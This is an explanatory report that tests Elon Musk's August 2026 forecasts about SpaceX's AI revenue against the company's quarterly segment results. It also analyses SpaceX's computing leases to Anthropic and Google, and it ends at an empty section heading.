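# Elon Musk's August 2026 forecast that AI will be 99% of SpaceX's value

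## What Musk told SpaceX staff, and what kind of company SpaceX was by then

In August 2026 Elon Musk, the founder and chief executive of the American rocket company SpaceX, told its employees that artificial intelligence (AI) would make up 99% of the company's value in about five years. He also predicted that SpaceX's AI revenue would overtake all its other revenue, including that from rockets and satellite internet, around September. SpaceX had first sold shares to the public only two months earlier and had owned an AI business for six months. In 2025 that business brought in 17% of the group's revenue and lost $6.4 billion.

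The 99% forecast runs to August 2031. The September forecast can already be checked, because SpaceX has published its third-quarter results. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported AI revenue of $7.6 billion for the quarter, more than the Starlink satellite internet service earned.

### The talk and its wording

Musk spoke for 29 minutes, according to Wall (2026), in *SpaceX could make $500 billion in 2028, Elon Musk says*. He was addressing a meeting of the whole staff, but SpaceX posted the video on X, the social network it owns, on Tuesday 11 August. *五年后AI将占到SpaceX价值的99%* (Hu, 2026), published by the business news site Yicai, gives the date as 12 August, which it was in China. SpaceX had held its first earnings call as a public company a week earlier, so investors were listening too.

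Terzo (2026), in *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Employees 'AI Will be 99% The Value of SpaceX'*, gives the fullest wording of the value forecast. Musk first said that "long-term, probably in four or five years," AI would be "99% of the value of SpaceX," then said, "I'd say five years for sure." He added that the whole company would by then be worth "some astronomical number." Terzo's headline fairly shortens the timing to "within 5 years," though it omits the looser first estimate. In the passages that Terzo, Wall and Hu reported, Musk did not explain how he would measure value.

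Musk corrected himself partway through his forecast for September, as quoted in *Elon Musk Says AI Revenue Will Eclipse the Rest of SpaceX* (2026), a Motley Fool article reprinted by Webull. He began with "Probably our AI revenue", broke off to say "not probably, definitely", and went on to say that it "will exceed all other SpaceX revenue probably in September, like next month." He was certain that AI revenue would pass the rest of the company's, but he still said "probably" about the month. He then said, without hedging, that AI would "significantly exceed" the rest in the fourth quarter.

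Most reports did not convey all of this. The Next Web's *Musk says SpaceX AI will out-earn rockets by September* quotes the correction without the "probably" that followed it, and treats September as a deadline Musk had set himself. Scott (2026), in *Elon Musk Says SpaceX AI Revenue Will Surpass Entire Space Business*, put "as soon as September" in the headline, and Hong (2026), in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*, wrote that AI revenue "could" surpass the rest "as soon as September." Both make the forecast safer than the one Musk gave by turning his best guess at the date into the earliest possible date, and Hong also changes his "will" to "could".

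Sources also differ on what Musk said AI would overtake. The headline of eWeek's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX AI Revenue Could Overtake Starlink* (2026) names only Starlink, which would be easier to pass, but the article explains that Musk meant all the other businesses combined. Terzo transcribes his words as "all other space revenue," while Wall and Webull have "all other SpaceX revenue," which is the wording that makes sense. If Terzo's version meant only the rocket business, the forecast would already have come true, because AI revenue passed rocket revenue in the second quarter.

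The worst error is applying the 99% to revenue. The Motley Fool's *Elon Musk Claims The Majority of SpaceX Revenue Will Be From AI* reports Musk as saying that 99% of revenue would come from AI in four to five years, and a photo caption in Hong's article makes the same mistake. Revenue is what customers pay in a given period. A company's value is what investors would pay to own it, and much of that price reflects profits they expect years later, so the two can differ greatly. SpaceX's businesses outside AI took in about $15.5 billion in 2025. If they never grew again, AI would still need about $1.5 trillion of yearly revenue to reach 99% of the total, which Musk did not predict in this sentence.

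### What else he claimed

The other forecasts in the talk use a few technical terms. *Training* means building an AI model from data, and *inference* means running the finished model for its users. Both need data centers full of specialized chips, and the industry measures their capacity by the electric power they can draw. One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SpaceX reports a "nameplate" figure, the power its equipment is rated to draw, which does not measure how busy the chips are or how much work they do per watt.

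Wall, Hu and The Next Web between them report these further claims:

- SpaceX aims to have 10 gigawatts of AI computing running by the end of 2027, up from 1.4 gigawatts in mid-2026.
- Each watt will probably be worth $30 to $50 a year, so that 10 gigawatts would bring in $300 billion to $500 billion of revenue annually.
- SpaceX will train Grok, its AI model and chatbot, on "the sum total of all SpaceX information", staff contributions included, which would make employees "effectively" the parents of the AI.
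- Grok 4.6, the next version of the model, was about a week from release.
- Training will stay on the ground, but inference will move into space, where SpaceX plans a fleet of computing satellites under the name Starmind.
- Starship, the large reusable rocket still in development, will raise what SpaceX can put into orbit from about 2,500 tons a year to more than a million, and perhaps to ten million.
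- Starlink, with nearly 11,000 satellites up and a target of 100,000, may in the end carry more than 90% of internet traffic.
- The amount of digital intelligence will probably come to exceed biological intelligence more than a trillion times over, provided that civilization keeps progressing.
- SpaceX has to succeed in AI software as well as hardware, because people need an AI that "cares about humanity".
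- Every employee who would like to visit the Moon or Mars will one day get the chance: "You have my word."

If the targeted computing capacity comes online at the end of 2027, its first full year of revenue will be 2028. Wall's article carries a correction because its original headline gave 2027 as the year for the $500 billion.

Musk had made several of these claims a week earlier, on SpaceX's 4 August 2026 earnings call. According to the company's transcript, he told analysts that computing capacity at the end of 2027 may be "closer to 10 gigawatts of compute than 5" and that Grok 4.6 was probably a week away. He also said that Grok 5 was due before the end of the year and would take in all the data SpaceX had ever produced, and that the first Starmind satellites would start launching in 2027. With the staff, he was mainly firmer about these claims. He presented capacity closer to 10 gigawatts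 than 5 as the company's goal and attached a revenue figure to it.

### How a rocket company came to own an AI business

SpaceX was founded in 2002 and became known for its reusable rockets. Since 2023 it has launched more than 80% of the mass sent to orbit worldwide each year, according to its own *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it had to file before selling shares to the public. Starlink began serving customers in 2020 and had about 10.3 million subscribers by the end of March 2026.

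SpaceX's AI business began as a separate company, xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 to develop Grok. On 28 March 2025 xAI acquired X, formerly Twitter, which Musk also controlled. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, including X. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that the companies had not disclosed the terms. The purchase also brought SpaceX large expenses. Only weeks earlier, Mississippi officials had announced that xAI would spend $20 billion on a data center near the Tennessee border, xAI's third in the Memphis area.

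Because Musk controlled both sides of each merger, accounting rules required SpaceX to restate its past results as though the companies had always been combined. The 2025 AI figures in SpaceX's accounts are therefore for a business it did not own at any point that year, though they are still the best baseline available.

The mergers also caused confusion about the company's name. In May, Musk wrote on X that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company" and become "SpaceXAI, the AI products from SpaceX" (Xinhua, *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company*, 2026). Some writers thought the whole group had been renamed. The Next Web wrote that SpaceX had "renamed itself SpaceXAI", and Social Media Today described a rebranded parent company, though it quoted X's head of product, Nikita Bier, who correctly called SpaceXAI "a division of SpaceX." The listed company is still Space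 Exploration Technologies Corp., the name used in the June prospectus and by S&P Global analysts Patra and Kapadia in *SpaceX postQ* (2026) on 14 August, three days after the talk.

SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange under the symbol SPCX on 12 June (Nusca, 2026, *What happened in SpaceX’s first earnings report as a public company*). It was the largest initial public offering on record, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). SpaceX offered 555.6 million shares at $135 each, for a total of $75 billion, the figure most reports give. Bret Johnsen, the finance chief, told analysts in August that SpaceX had raised about $85.7 billion after costs. The figures probably differ because the prospectus gave the underwriting banks the right to buy another 83.3 million shares at the same price. If the banks bought all of them, the total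 before fees was about $86.3 billion.

SpaceX told buyers that it would spend some of the money from the offering on AI computing. Musk expected to hold about 82.4% of the votes afterward, through a class of stock that carries ten votes a share. SpaceX warned in the prospectus that he would be able to decide any matter put to shareholders. He can therefore choose the directors who approve the spending behind his forecasts.

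### The three segments

SpaceX reports results separately for each line of business, which it calls a segment. The Space segment launches satellites, cargo and crews for customers. Most of SpaceX's launches carry its own Starlink satellites, so the segment's revenue is a poor measure of the rockets' value to the rest of the company. The Connectivity segment is mostly Starlink.

At the time of the prospectus, the AI segment included the data centers, Grok and the social network X. "AI revenue" in Musk's sense therefore includes advertising and subscriptions on X as well as rent from other companies that use SpaceX's chips. When Musk gave the talk, SpaceX was about to add Cursor, which makes AI coding software, but had not yet completed the purchase. SpaceX has since renamed the segment "Super Intelligence", according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44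 Billion in Capex* (2026), which cites the third-quarter filing.

Two more accounting terms are needed to read the 2025 results. *Operating income* is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest and tax. *Capital expenditure* is money spent on things that last, such as chips, buildings and satellites. A company does not subtract that spending from operating income all at once. It spreads the cost over the years in which it expects to use the asset, so a year of heavy building weighs on the profits of later years. SpaceX reported the following for 2025:

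| Segment | Revenue | Operating income | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | $11.39 billion | $4.42 billion | $4.18 billion |
| Space | $4.09 billion | −$0.66 billion | $3.83 billion |
| AI | $3.20 billion | −$6.36 billion | $12.73 billion |
| Whole company | $18.67 billion | −$2.59 billion | $20.74 billion |

Starlink was the only one of the three segments to make an operating profit. The loss in Space is less alarming than it looks, because it included $3.0 billion of research and development on Starship, without which the segment would have been comfortably profitable. Tunguz, a venture capitalist who went through the filing, put the AI segment's operating margin at −199%, meaning it lost about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. AI was the smallest segment by revenue but accounted for 61% of capital expenditure.

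That spending had grown from under $0.5 billion in 2023 to $5.6 billion in 2024 and $12.7 billion in 2025, and it reached $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026 alone. Computing capacity rose from 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 0.8 a year later. SpaceX could not have paid for this from its own operations, which generated $6.8 billion of cash in 2025, about a third of what it spent on long-lived assets. It raised $26.4 billion from financing that year.

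When Musk told staff that AI would be 99% of SpaceX's value, the company was, on its last full-year accounts, a satellite internet provider with a rocket business and a very expensive AI project. The day after the listing, Fortune (2026) still called Starlink "the jewel", though it noted that AI made up 93% of the future market SpaceX had described to investors. But the 2025 accounts include no rent from Anthropic or Google, two AI developers that signed up for SpaceX's computing capacity only in May and June of 2026.

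## AI revenue passing all other revenue in September

Musk's forecast for September very probably came true, if "AI revenue" means the revenue of SpaceX's AI segment. SpaceX publishes no monthly figures, but from July to September 2026 the segment had revenue of $7.56 billion, compared with $7.02 billion for the rest of the company. The segment's revenue includes advertising on X, and if that is counted as ordinary media revenue instead, AI brought in less than the rest of the company over the quarter. AI also earned far less profit than Starlink.

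### What AI had to overtake

In its last results before the talk, SpaceX (2026) reported revenue of $7.81 billion for the second quarter, April to June. The AI segment brought in $2.56 billion, Connectivity $4.29 billion and Space $962 million. Connectivity and Space together brought in $5.25 billion, slightly more than twice AI's revenue. AI revenue averaged about $0.85 billion a month, and all other revenue averaged $1.75 billion.

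SpaceX's AI segment tripled its revenue in the second quarter, from $818 million in the first. Nearly all of that growth came from cloud services agreements, under which other companies rent SpaceX's computing capacity. These agreements added $1.6 billion. Without them, AI revenue would have grown by only about $140 million, to about $0.96 billion. Anthropic and Google had signed up in May and June, so the second quarter included only part of a normal quarter's rent, and the third would include much more.

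Musk also knew things that his audience outside the company did not. Six weeks into the third quarter, he presumably knew what the AI segment had earned in July and how much more capacity SpaceX was about to hand over to customers. SpaceX also expected to finish buying the coding company Cursor before the quarter ended, which would add Cursor's sales to the AI total. He was forecasting about a month ahead, largely from signed contracts, so his success is weak evidence for his forecast about 2031, which no contract covers.

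### The third quarter

SpaceX published its third-quarter results on 20 October. The table compares them with the two earlier quarters of 2026, in millions of dollars. The third-quarter figures for Space are the company's totals minus the other two segments.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | 818 | 2,561 | 7,560 |
| Connectivity revenue | 3,257 | 4,291 | 5,248 |
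| Space revenue | 619 | 962 | 1,767 |
| Total revenue | 4,694 | 7,814 | 14,575 |
| AI revenue minus all other revenue | −3,058 | −2,692 | +545 |
| AI operating income | −2,469 | −1,257 | 431 |
| Connectivity operating income | 1,188 | 1,656 | 2,367 |
| Space operating income | −662 | −542 | about 0 |
| Total operating income | −1,943 | −143 | about 2,790 |

AI's share of SpaceX's revenue rose from 17% in the first quarter to 33% in the second and 52% in the third. Third-quarter AI revenue exceeded Connectivity revenue by $2.3 billion, the comparison in the headline of *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026). Musk had compared AI with everything else the company sells, a harder test, and by that measure AI led by $545 million, or about 8%.

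AI needed more than the $5.25 billion in revenue that the August figures suggested, because the other segments' combined revenue grew by a third in one quarter. If AI revenue had only doubled, as those figures seemed to require, it would have fallen $1.9 billion short. It had to reach 2.7 times its second-quarter level, and it grew to almost three times that level.

Connectivity supplied $957 million of the growth in non-AI revenue. According to EconoTimes, Starlink had 13.6 million consumer subscribers at the end of September, 1.6 million more than three months earlier. At the second-quarter average of $66 a month per subscriber, the new subscribers explain only about a third of the increase, so most of it probably came from businesses, governments and equipment sales. Sales to businesses and governments had already grown 63% in the second quarter.

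Space revenue rose by $805 million, or 84%, although SpaceX flew only 12 launches for customers, up from 10 the quarter before. Revenue in this segment is irregular because it depends on which missions fly and when SpaceX can book payments for development work. It was about $1.67 billion in the third quarter of 2025, then fell by roughly half in the fourth, based on the full-year total.

By October, analysts already expected AI revenue to exceed that of the other two segments combined, by less than $0.1 billion. Gerut listed their average forecasts from before the results: $6.47 billion for AI, $4.92 billion for Connectivity and $1.46 billion for Space. All three segments beat these forecasts, AI by the widest margin.

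### Whether it happened in September

SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report it must file with the US securities regulator, reports income only for three-month and nine-month periods, so any statement about September alone is an inference from the quarterly figures.

AI revenue exceeded all other revenue by $545 million over the three months, an average of about $180 million a month. It could have trailed in September only if it had led by more than $545 million in July and August combined. That would be strange for the fastest-growing segment, particularly as SpaceX owned Cursor for all of September but only half of August. This inference rests on the premise that AI's lead was no smaller in September than its average for the quarter.

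If the premise is wrong, the most likely reason is a burst of Space revenue at the end of September. If AI and Connectivity each earned the same amount in every month of the quarter, AI was $0.77 billion ahead of Connectivity in September, and Space would have needed more than that, or 44% of its revenue for the quarter, to make the premise false. Space revenue is irregular enough that this could happen. But AI revenue was surely not the same every month. If it rose in a straight line from the second quarter's monthly average to the third's, and kept rising at that rate, AI earned about $3.1 billion in September. On the same assumption, Connectivity earned about $1.9 billion, and Space would have needed about $1.2 billion, or about 70% of its revenue for the quarter, in that month alone.

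On the same straight line, AI revenue would have trailed all other revenue by about $0.2 billion in July, led by about the same amount in August and led by $0.5 billion in September. That puts the crossing in August, when Musk told staff that it would probably come in September, so he would have been slightly too cautious. This is only a rough estimate because rent from computing contracts rises in steps as customers receive new capacity, and a large delivery in September could mean the crossing came that month. Even so, one can say with some confidence that AI revenue was above all other revenue by the end of September and that Musk was right to within a month or so.

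### What counts as AI revenue

SpaceX splits the AI segment's revenue into two lines. Advertising, which X sells, brought in $538 million in the third quarter. "Solutions and infrastructure" brought in $7.022 billion from everything else: rent for computing capacity, subscriptions to Grok and X, and Cursor. Advertising revenue was $367 million in the second quarter, 14% lower than a year before, and then rose 47% in the third.

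Almost all of AI's lead for the quarter comes from that $538 million. Without it, AI revenue is $7.022 billion and the other segments' revenue is $7.015 billion. Excluding X's subscriptions too would probably erase the remaining $7 million lead. SpaceX does not report them separately here, but a social network of that size probably sold more than $7 million of subscriptions in three months.

Excluding advertising from the comparison is slightly odd, though, because X's advertisers pay SpaceX. If their money is not AI revenue, it belongs in "all other SpaceX revenue", which then exceeds AI revenue by $531 million.

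Cursor is the other doubtful item, because SpaceX did not own it when Musk spoke. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) reported from a regulatory filing that the purchase took effect on 14 August, three days after the talk. SpaceX therefore owned Cursor for 48 of the quarter's 92 days. Quiver Quantitative's *SpaceX to Acquire AI Coding Startup Cursor in $60 Billion Deal*, written in June, put Cursor's annualized revenue at about $2.6 billion. At that rate, Cursor would bring in about $340 million in 48 days. AI would still have led by about $200 million without it.

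That estimate is probably a little low, since Cursor was growing fast. But to have made the difference, Cursor would have had to bring in more than $545 million in those 48 days, or about $4.1 billion annualized. Its sales would have had to grow by almost 60% between June and late summer. That is possible for an AI company in 2026, but AI revenue probably exceeded all other revenue that quarter even without Cursor's sales.

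The next table compares the alternatives in billions of dollars. The two rows without Cursor are estimates based on its June sales.

| What counts as AI revenue | AI | The rest | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole segment, as SpaceX reports it | 7.56 | 7.02 | +0.55 |
| The segment without Cursor | 7.22 | 7.02 | +0.20 |
| The segment without advertising | 7.02 | 7.02 | +0.01 |
| The segment without Cursor or advertising | 6.68 | 7.02 | −0.34 |
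| The segment with advertising moved to the rest | 7.02 | 7.55 | −0.53 |

It is fair to judge Musk by the first row. SpaceX had put X's advertising in the AI segment well before the talk, including in the results it had published the week before, and had told investors to expect the Cursor purchase within the quarter. He did not change the definition to suit his forecast, and listeners who knew the accounts would have understood him to mean the segment. The last row is a better guide to whether artificial intelligence now outsells rockets and satellite internet at SpaceX, since X's advertising would exist without any of the data centers.

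Musk may have been right about September even by that stricter count. On the straight-line estimate, AI revenue exceeded all other revenue that month by about $0.5 billion. X's advertising brings in about $0.18 billion a month, and moving it from AI to other revenue narrows the gap by twice that amount, which would still leave AI ahead by nearly $0.2 billion. Excluding Cursor as well would make the two totals about equal.

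### Revenue without much profit

AI produced 52% of SpaceX's revenue but only about 15% of its operating income. The segment's operating income was $431 million, while Connectivity's was $2.37 billion on lower sales. AI's operating margin was less than 6%, compared with 45% for Connectivity, which was up from the 38.6% that Fortune (2026) reported for the second quarter.

AI's $431 million profit in the third quarter was still a large improvement on its losses of $1.26 billion in the second quarter and $2.47 billion in the first. It became profitable because its revenue rose by $5.0 billion between the second and third quarters, while its costs rose by $3.3 billion, from $3.8 billion to $7.1 billion.

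The second-quarter accounts show more clearly how renting out chips changes the result. An AI developer that trains its own models pays for chips, buildings and electricity long before the models earn anything. SpaceX books much of that expense as research and development. If it rents the same chips to another company, the costs continue, but a customer now pays to use them. Between the first and second quarters, the AI segment's research spending fell by $201 million, while the direct cost of what it sold rose by $650 million. Those changes are consistent with SpaceX moving chips from its own research to paying customers, though they could have other causes.

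Costs rose by $0.5 billion in that quarter while revenue rose by $1.7 billion, so about 70 cents of each extra dollar of revenue reduced the loss. In the third quarter, the figure was 34 cents. In the spring, SpaceX was probably renting out mostly equipment that was already running, and by the summer it was meeting more of the demand with new equipment, which added costs. Cursor will also have contributed to the drop, since SpaceX took on its staff and running costs along with its sales. The segment's costs were $4.6 billion higher than a year earlier, which SpaceX attributed mainly to building computing infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. AI revenue in that earlier quarter was $813 million, which implies an operating loss of about $1.7 billion at the time.

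AI's profit also depends heavily on how long SpaceX expects its chips to last, which determines how much of their cost it records as depreciation each period. In the second quarter, depreciation and similar charges came to $1.89 billion, about half of the AI segment's costs. A 23% increase in those charges would wipe out an operating profit of $431 million. The segment has been more profitable than it appears if the chips last longer than SpaceX assumes, and less profitable, possibly even unprofitable, if they wear out or become obsolete sooner.

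These charges are growing quickly across the company. SpaceX reports *adjusted EBITDA*, a measure of profit that excludes interest, tax, depreciation and the cost of paying staff in shares, among other things. In the third quarter it was $8.8 billion, about $6.0 billion more than operating income, compared with a gap of $3.7 billion one quarter earlier. SpaceX's plans for more data centers will increase depreciation further, so AI revenue has to keep growing to keep the segment's profit from falling.

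Over the first nine months of 2026, the AI segment lost $3.3 billion and Connectivity earned $5.2 billion, with Starlink still paying for part of the AI business.

Reports of the third quarter differ on how much the whole company's results improved. SpaceX's net income, its profit after all expenses, including interest and tax, was $4.4 billion. Gerut compared this with a loss of $5.5 billion a year earlier. Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2026) gives the earlier loss as $1.1 billion and the improvement as $5.5 billion. Investing.com's figures are consistent, because going from a loss of $1.1 billion to a profit of $4.4 billion is a change of $5.5 billion. Gerut seems to have mistaken the improvement for the earlier loss.

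Neither net figure is much use for judging the AI business. Net income was $1.6 billion higher than operating income in the third quarter, so at least that much came from sources other than the three segments' operations, such as investment gains or a tax credit.

### The fourth quarter

Musk forecast that AI revenue would "significantly exceed" all other revenue in the fourth quarter, but he did not say by how much. An 8% lead, as in the third quarter, would hardly be significant, though few people would dispute the word if AI revenue were 50% higher than the other segments' combined revenue.

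SpaceX will own Cursor for all 92 days of the fourth quarter, and at Cursor's June sales rate the extra weeks alone would add about $0.3 billion to AI revenue. AI should also have ended September earning more per month than its summer average. If AI and the other businesses kept up their estimated September pace, AI would take in about $9.2 billion from October to December and the rest $7.6 billion, a lead of 21%. If each instead grew by as many dollars as it did in the third quarter, AI would reach $12.6 billion and the others $8.8 billion, a lead of 43%.

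SpaceX's management has aimed higher than either estimate. Fortune reported that in August the finance chief, Bret Johnsen, considered annualized revenue of $100 billion within reach in December and expected cloud contracts and Cursor to produce the increase. That would require $8.3 billion in one month, compared with an average of $4.9 billion a month in the third quarter. Even if the figure is for the whole company and not for AI alone, the other segments would probably contribute only $2.5 billion to $3 billion, so AI would have to bring in $5 billion or more, about twice as much.

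A less arbitrary test of "significantly" would be whether AI revenue exceeds all other revenue for the full calendar year. From January to September, AI revenue was $10.9 billion and all other revenue was $16.1 billion, so AI would have to exceed other revenue by more than $5.2 billion in the last three months. Musk did not promise this, and AI would fall short under both simple estimates above. It might still lead for the year if the company reaches Johnsen's target well before the end of December.

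If Space revenue drops in the fourth quarter as it did in 2025, AI's lead will widen by several hundred million dollars even if AI revenue stays flat. The main risk is delay, since customers pay for capacity that SpaceX has delivered. SpaceX listed the difficulty of completing data centers and obtaining enough power and chips among the risks to its forecasts. Boucher reported that Johnsen told analysts capital expenditure would roughly double in the fourth quarter, to between $35 billion and $40 billion. Much of what that money buys will not generate revenue until 2027.

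AI revenue looks very likely to exceed all other revenue in the quarter ending 31 December, and more likely than not to exceed it by more than 20%. SpaceX reported its second-quarter results five weeks after the quarter ended and its third-quarter results in less than three, so these results could come in late January or February 2027. Companies often take longer to report the fourth quarter because of the year-end audit, and SpaceX, as a newly listed company, has until 31 March to file its annual report.

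## The computing leases to Anthropic and Google

AI revenue passed SpaceX's other revenue mainly because one customer rented a large number of chips. That customer paid about $5.03 billion in the third quarter of 2026, two thirds of the AI segment's revenue. It is almost certainly Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with SpaceX's Grok. From early 2027, either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice.

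### Why SpaceX had chips to spare

xAI built two large data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus and Colossus II, to train Grok. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it had the first group of chips at Colossus running in 122 days, inside the shell of an old factory, and the first group at Colossus II in 91. A new 100-megawatt data center usually takes about two years. By June 2026 the two sites had about a gigawatt of compute between them.

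SpaceX had more difficulty putting all of its computing capacity to work on Grok. Bloomberg reported in June that the company had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the first Colossus to its other data centers (cited in Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, so a slow link between two buildings leaves chips idle, and fast chips have to wait for older ones. A customer that uses only one building avoids the slow link, so the first Colossus may have been worth more to a tenant than to SpaceX.

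Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) pointed to two other reasons to rent out the unused chips. The revenue would be welcome for the coming share offering, and Musk was feuding with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" only three months earlier. Anthropic was badly short of computing capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at a rate that would multiply them 80-fold in a year.

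### The Anthropic terms

SpaceX owns and runs the chips, and the customer pays a fixed monthly fee to use them. Because SpaceX hands over the capacity in stages, the fee starts low and rises during a *ramp*. Neither side can cancel during an initial period. After that, either can give notice, and the lease ends 90 days later unless they agree otherwise. A lease with an end date three years away can therefore bind the customer for only a few months.

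Anthropic announced its lease on 6 May without giving a price. It said the deal covered all the capacity of the first Colossus, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed in its filing for the share offering that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the three-year total in its headline. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the filing that allowed either party to end the deal on 90 days' notice and did not mention an initial period.

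The final prospectus, dated 12 June, added an initial three-month period in which Anthropic could not give notice. It also gave the number of chips as about 325,000, across both Memphis sites. At the full fee, Anthropic was paying about $3,850 a month for each chip, or a little over $5 an hour. Anthropic could have given notice in August at the earliest and ended the lease by early November. This matches the 180-day lease Musk described on 28 May, and means the "nearly $45 billion" contract guaranteed SpaceX six months of rent.

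In late September Reuters saw a draft of the filing for Anthropic's own share offering, which showed that the most Anthropic could owe SpaceX had risen to $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The figure was $120.5 billion when Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several agreements, signed or amended between May and October, that run into 2029. Anthropic expected to have all the capacity in December and to pay about $3.1 billion a month from then on, two and a half times the June fee. Neither side can give the 90 days' notice to cancel before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Anthropic's updated filing of 10 November gave the same figures.

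Anthropic has not said which month of 2029 the leases end in. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a newsletter post that compares the two companies' filings, calculated that payments would reach $120.5 billion between late July and early December 2029. The payments SpaceX has already reported narrow this to October or November, if Anthropic spends the full amount. If the leases still end in May 2029, as the June terms specified, Anthropic would spend at least $14 billion less than the full amount.

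Much more of the money depends on nobody cancelling the leases. The initial periods and notice could bind both companies until roughly the end of June 2027 at the latest. If both keep to the leases until then and Anthropic pays the full fee from October, Anthropic will have paid at most $35 billion since May 2026, less than 30% of $120.5 billion.

SpaceX also has to deliver the computing capacity it has leased. In July, plaintiffs were asking a court to order SpaceX to shut down the gas turbines that power Colossus II, arguing that it lacked the permits to run them. 钛媒体 warned in *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* that this could endanger part of the Anthropic contract. The headline refers to a shutdown order, but the article describes only a request for one. Anthropic's payments rose steeply over the same summer.

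### Google and Reflection AI

Google signed on 5 June. It agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to The Primer Desk (2026), an analysis of SpaceX's second-quarter filing. That comes to about $30 billion over 33 months. Here too, either side can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, as Kowalski (2026) pointed out in late November in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*. Musk was saying at the time that Google would like to rent more, but he is the only source for that. Google runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so its need for someone else's chips is good evidence of how scarce they were in 2026.

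| | Anthropic, June terms | Anthropic, October terms | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion | $920 million |
| Full fee starts | July 2026 | December 2026 | October 2026 |
| End of term | May 2029 | 2029 | June 2029 |
| Total if nobody cancels | about $45 billion | up to $120.5 billion | about $30 billion |
| First possible notice | August 2026 | January and March 2027 | 2027 |

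Reflection AI, an American startup that develops models for others to download and run, also rents capacity from SpaceX. Its lease must be much smaller than Anthropic's. SpaceX has to disclose any customer that supplies more than 10% of its revenue, and in the third quarter there were only two, Anthropic and what was probably the US government. Reflection therefore paid less than $1.46 billion that quarter, and very likely far less.

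Google, Reflection and any other tenants besides Anthropic accounted for about $1 billion of the AI segment's $7.56 billion for the quarter, by a rough estimate. That is the remainder after subtracting $5.03 billion from Anthropic, $0.54 billion from advertising, about $0.34 billion from Cursor and about $0.6 billion from subscriptions and other sales, if those stayed at their second-quarter level. On that estimate, Google was probably already paying something for early capacity before its full fee began in October.

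Rent of all kinds came to about $6 billion in the third quarter, or 42% of SpaceX's revenue. The description of *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) says SpaceX makes "more than half its money" this way. That was too high for the third quarter, when even the accounting line that combines rent with Cursor and the subscriptions made up only 48% of revenue. It could become true in the fourth quarter, with Google paying its full fee and Anthropic's fee still rising.

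From December, the two big leases should bring in $4.0 billion a month, or $48 billion a year. That is nearly half of the $100 billion in annualized revenue that SpaceX's finance chief thought the company could reach that month. When he mentioned the target in August, Musk interrupted to say SpaceX would get there "if we basically did nothing", as quoted in The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. On the terms published at the time, the leases were worth only $26 billion a year, so either Musk was counting on a larger Anthropic lease that investors did not yet know about, or he was exaggerating.

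### How much depends on one customer

SpaceX's largest computing tenant, identified only as "Customer B" in its third-quarter report, supplied 34.5% of the quarter's $14.58 billion in revenue. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic on 29 October, citing one person familiar with the matter, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not respond.

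Judging by the accounts, Customer B is almost certainly Anthropic. Customer B accounted for 19.5% of second-quarter revenue, or $1.52 billion, and 24.2% of revenue for the first nine months, or $6.55 billion. Its second- and third-quarter payments add up to the same $6.55 billion, so it paid little or nothing from January to March. It began paying large sums between April and June, as Anthropic did. Google did not sign until June, and its fee for a full quarter would be $2.76 billion, far less than Customer B paid in the third quarter.

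Customer B paid a third more than the $3.75 billion Anthropic would have owed for three months at the June fee. If Customer B is Anthropic, it was already renting extra capacity during the summer, well before it published the new terms.

Anthropic's rent rose by $3.5 billion between the second and third quarters, which was 70% of the AI segment's growth. Without Anthropic, AI revenue would have been about $2.5 billion, little more than a third of the other two segments' revenue, and Musk's forecast for September would have been wrong by a wide margin. If SpaceX's costs had stayed the same, a 9% cut in Anthropic's rent would have eliminated the AI segment's first operating profit.

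For most of its history, SpaceX's most important customer was the US government. Besides Anthropic, only one customer supplied more than 10% of revenue in the third quarter. That customer supplied 16.6% and was probably several government agencies counted together, according to 杨 in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*. Its share was about a fifth in 2025. Musk expects NASA to account for less than 5% of revenue in 2026. Unlike the government, Anthropic competes with SpaceX, because it sells the same kind of product as Grok. SpaceX therefore earns most of its AI revenue by helping a competitor serve more users.

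The dependence will probably increase. Anthropic paid an average of $1.68 billion a month over the summer and is due to pay almost twice that from December.

### The argument over the exit clause

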